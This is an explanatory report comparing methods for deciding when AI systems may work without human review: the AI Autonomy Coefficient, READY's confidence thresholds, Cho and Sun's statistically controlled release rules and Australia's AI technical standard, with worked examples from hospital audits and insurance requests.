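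The coefficient is 780 / 1,000, or 0.78, so the system fails, even though it was right on 88% of requests and the caseworker on 84%. If retraining made it copy 50 of the caseworker's mistakes, the coefficient would rise to 0.83 and the system would pass, but its accuracy would fall to 83%.

The procedure is flawed because it counts every disagreement as the AI's failure. A blind second opinion on both disputed and agreed requests, like the one suggested for Utah's pilot, would help show who was right.

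Passing doesn't show that a system is useful either, since a program that approved all the insurer's requests would score 0.9. Once the system is live, people no longer decide each request alongside it, so the insurer can't use disagreement to find the requests that need a caseworker.

The coefficient is better for checking a company's marketing than for judging safety. Penda's assistant would score zero because a clinician makes every decision, as Penda intended. Mairittha and colleagues acknowledge that their 0.5 threshold may not suit medicine or aviation.

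### READY and the cheapest sufficient review

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, assumes that people will check some of the agent's work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI develop READY and test it on audits of old hospital records.

In one audit, an AI agent determines whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and every reading in the 48 hours after the scan. The answer is yes if any reading is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the usual level or at least 1.5 times that level. For example, if the usual level is 1.0 mg/dL, readings of 1.1 and 1.4 mean yes. The agent should answer that data are lacking if the record contains only one later reading and it is normal,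 and that the case is medically ambiguous if the patient was already on long-term dialysis. It also states its confidence as a percentage.

A hospital using READY has to supply the agent, a set of representative cases with reference answers, a reliability target and the cost of human review. It also needs a figure for how often reviewers reach the right answer. The procedure then runs as follows:

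1. Run the agent on every case and record its answers and confidence.
2. Divide the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half.
3. On the development half, try different confidence thresholds. The hospital would accept answers at or above the threshold and send the rest to a reviewer.
4. Choose the cheapest threshold that beats the target by a safety margin, here five percentage points.
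5. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the held-out half. The agent qualifies if the 95% lower bound on reliability reaches the target.

Reliability here means the share of cases that the agent and reviewers together get right:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the accuracy of the reviewers. The team tested 16 agents on 750 cases with a target of 76%, and assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. These four results show the range:

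| Agent | Accuracy alone (development half) | Sent to review | Reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by reviewing everything |

For Sonnet 5, the published figures imply 264 accepted answers in the held-out half, about 221 of them correct. The lower bound on the accuracy of accepted answers is 79.5%, so the lower bound on reliability is 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90%, or 82.6%.

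Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence predicts its errors less well. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy without review, yet it was the only agent that failed. Its low review rate had looked sufficient on the development half. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have made it pass, because they would have seen only 41 of the 375 held-out cases.

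READY is much stricter than a simple pass mark because it applies the target to the lower bound. Utah's 98% rule allows Legion Health up to four disagreements in its first 250 requests. If the state required the 95% lower bound to exceed 98%, Legion could have only one.

### How much READY's guarantee covers

Qualification gives 95% confidence that an agent's reliability meets the target, provided that future cases resemble the test cases, the agent doesn't change, and reviewers are as accurate as assumed. Nobody measured the assumed 90% reviewer accuracy, and reviewers would receive the cases in which the agent was least confident, which are probably harder than average. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but another agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, would need 89%. A hospital could test its own reviewers against these break-even figures, which Chatrath and colleagues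 report.

A target of 76% is also low, since it allows about a quarter of the audits to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to review. This is partly because the safety margin raises the 85% target to 90% on the development half, and 90% is the most that the assumed reviewers can achieve.

The guarantee applies to the whole mixture of cases. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the cases, has 25 audit questions with 30 patients each, so the held-out half contains about 15 kidney-injury cases. If an agent got all 15 right, its error rate on that question could still be as high as 18%. A hospital that wants to automate only the kidney audit needs to qualify the agent on many more kidney cases.

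The reference answers are another weak point. Clinicians developed the questions and criteria and reviewed a sample of the answers, but three AI models produced most of the answers. All three models agreed on 556 cases, two of the three agreed on 183, and clinicians decided the other 11. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 agents tested. If the models shared a mistake, an agent that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

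When success also required the agent to avoid prohibited shortcuts in its investigation, average review across all the targets rose from 53% to 70%. READY allows a separate limit on severe failures, but the main hospital test didn't use one, so a missed kidney injury counted the same as a false alarm.

### Choosing what to automate from expert ratings

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) has experts rate the AI's answers before release instead of assuming how good anyone is. The method suits a common design where one AI model writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections. The first model can then revise its answer, for up to ten rounds in the paper's tests.

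A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds the AI may take. Three possible scores and ten possible round limits give 30 rules. The organisation also chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers, here 5%, and how sure it wants to be, here 90%. It then does the following:

1. Take a new task, pick one of the three scores at random, and run the AI until an answer reaches that score or the rounds run out.
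2. If an answer gets through, have an expert mark it right or wrong. Repeat until the experts have rated a number of answers fixed beforehand.
3. For each of the 30 rules, count the rated answers it would have released and the errors among them.
4. Approve the rules for which the evidence of an error rate below 5% is strong enough.
5. Use the approved rule that automates the most work. If none qualifies, send every task to an expert.

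The fourth step is the difficult one. Suppose experts rate 45 answers that one rule would release and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%, so a test of that rule alone would approve it. But the organisation is testing 30 rules and will pick the most generous one that passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false approval among k independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, where δ is the chance in each test. With δ = 0.1 and 30 rules that are all just too unreliable, the chance is 96%. The true figure would be lower because a single rating can count towards several rules, so the tests aren't independent, but testing many rules still makes a false approval more likely.

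Cho and Sun therefore divide the permitted 10% among the rules before collecting any ratings. Each of the three rules that allow all ten rounds gets 1.1%, and each of the other 27 gets about 0.25%. A ten-round rule now needs 88 error-free ratings instead of 45, and a shorter rule needs 118. The organisation considers the rules in order, starting with the one whose evidence is strongest relative to its share, and stops approving at the first rule that falls short. When it approves a rule, that rule's share passes to those remaining, so a second ten-round rule would need only 86 error-free ratings.

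This procedure is a weighted form of Holm's 1979 method, and it works even when the tests overlap. *Learn then Test* (2021) had already used such corrections to select safe settings for a prediction system. Cho and Sun add a way to collect the ratings when an organisation has no labelled data.

The chosen rule is proven to have an error rate of no more than 5%, with at least 90% probability. The proof assumes that the pilot tasks are independent and come from the same population as the later work, and that both AI models stay fixed. It doesn't require the verifier's scores to be accurate. The 5% is an average over all released answers, so errors could be much more common in one kind of task.

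### What the ratings bought

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about companies' financial reports. They used an answer key, an automatic grader and AI-assisted checks instead of a panel of experts. They repeated each test 30 times with different samples, using 1,000 to 5,000 ratings each time.

The method approved a rule in only three of 30 repetitions with 1,000 ratings, and in 29 of 30 with 5,000. It approved the same rule each time, one that required a perfect score within ten rounds. That rule automated 25% of the 1,000 held-out questions, with three errors in 250 answers. Repetitions without an approved rule automated nothing, so the average share of new questions automated was 2.5% with 1,000 ratings and 24.2% with 5,000.

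So many ratings were needed because most went to answers that had reached one of the two lower scores. At most about one in eight concerned the rule that eventually won. If rating an answer takes as long as doing the task, it takes 20,000 tasks to recover the time spent on 5,000 ratings. This is reasonable for an insurer with 2,000 requests a week, but not for a small office.

Simpler rules did worse. Rules that released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. A rule that required three perfect scores in a row automated only 1.3% of questions.

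On a harder set of questions, the method approved nothing at the 5% limit, even with 800 ratings. The perfect-score rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, so it was probably good enough, but the ratings weren't enough to show this with the required confidence. At a 10% limit, the method approved the rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. The closer a system's error rate is to the limit, the more ratings it needs. In simulations, the number needed rose from 600 when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit to 16,300 when it was one point below.

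### Australia's standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers government AI systems from design to retirement. It separates required criteria, which an agency must meet to comply with the standard, from recommended ones. The explanatory notes are mostly optional. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the standard in July 2025 and encouraged agencies to begin applying it.

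Criterion 117 requires a phased roll-out. The notes suggest starting with a subset of users or splitting traffic between the old and new versions. Criterion 118 requires readiness checks and a managed process for changes. The checks typically cover the code, model and data together. The notes also advise agencies to record why they are releasing or updating a system and to consider whether they can switch off automatic updates to the model.

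These release criteria set no numerical thresholds. The Digital Transformation Agency doesn't specify an error rate, a number of test cases or a share of users for the first phase. Its 2026 addendum on AI agents requires agencies to confirm that data quality, governance and security are fit for an agent's level of autonomy before taking it beyond early design or experiments, but sets no numerical threshold for this either.

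A single numerical limit would make little sense for both a chatbot and a welfare decision, so each agency should have to write down its own limits before testing. Otherwise it could meet these requirements and still, like Amsterdam, have no stated limit to judge its pilot against.

### What each rule does after a failure

| Rule | Response when the system fails |
|---|---|
| AI Autonomy Coefficient | Retrain or re-engineer the system and test it again |
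| READY | Choose more human review during development; after a failed final test, withhold approval until new cases support a revised rule |
| Cho and Sun | Send every task to experts |
| Australian standard | Stop the system or roll it back; the agency decides what to do next |

Sending every task to experts is the safest immediate response, but it doesn't fix the system. The coefficient is the only rule that requires re-engineering, but its algorithm goes back to training on the original data, which may be only tuning.

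None of the three research procedures identifies why a system failed. For example, the model that read ultrasound images of infants' kidneys failed because the new images were in a different file format. Engineers relying on the coefficient might have retrained the model even though it was sound. With Cho and Sun's fallback, doctors would have read every image, which would have protected patients while someone looked for the fault.

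The procedures also don't include a step for narrowing the task. Confidence thresholds reduce the number of cases the AI handles alone, but they don't exclude a type of case it handles badly. EAGLE's developers made that kind of exclusion themselves when they limited their lung cancer model to samples from the original tumour.

Cho and Sun's results suggest when to redesign and when to keep testing. On the hard questions, rules that accepted a score of 0.90 or 0.95 had error rates of 12% to 14%, and more ratings would only have confirmed that they were too unreliable. An organisation could require a redesign whenever the lower bound on the error rate exceeds its limit. With 20 errors in 200 rated answers, for example, that bound is above 6%, so collecting more ratings to try to meet a 5% limit would be pointless.

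### Changed cases and repeated tests

A guarantee can fail even if the AI stays the same, because the mix of requests can change. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly approves 1% of requests for walking frames and 10% of requests for shower chairs. If chairs make up 20% of requests in the pilot, the overall error rate is 2.8%, below a 5% limit. If a hospital then sends more patients home early and chairs rise to 60% of requests, the error rate becomes 6.4%, above the limit.

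The coefficient might not reveal this, because in live use it measures how often people step in. A system that stays confident while making more mistakes keeps the same score. Chatrath and colleagues warn that READY's result doesn't apply to a different population, but they leave the design of monitoring to others. Cho and Sun's release rule stays fixed after approval.

The Australian standard fills this gap because, according to the law firm Mallesons, it makes monitoring after release mandatory. The insurer could have an expert check 250 randomly chosen approvals each month. In the example above, the expected number of errors would rise from seven to 16, which would be easy to notice.

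Retesting a failed system on the same cases breaks the guarantees in another way, because its developers can adjust it to fit those cases. READY prohibits such retesting, but the coefficient's algorithm allows it and doesn't limit the number of attempts. The researchers calculated that GLM-5.2 would have qualified with a larger safety margin and 32% of cases sent to review. They used the held-out cases to find this, so a hospital that wanted to use that setting would have to test it on new ones.

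READY is less strict about changing the target. If an organisation changes only its assumptions, including the target, it may recalculate the result from existing records. GLM-5.2's lower bound was 72.5%, so a hospital that reduced its target from 76% to 72% after the test could turn the failure into a pass. The record should therefore include the date the hospital set its target.

An organisation can still run pilots until one succeeds, even if each pilot uses new cases. Under Cho and Sun's method, five pilots of a system with no acceptable rule could raise the risk of a bad approval from 10% to 41%. Allowing a 2% risk for each of five planned pilots would keep the total at 10%, but a ten-round rule would then need 120 clean ratings instead of 88.
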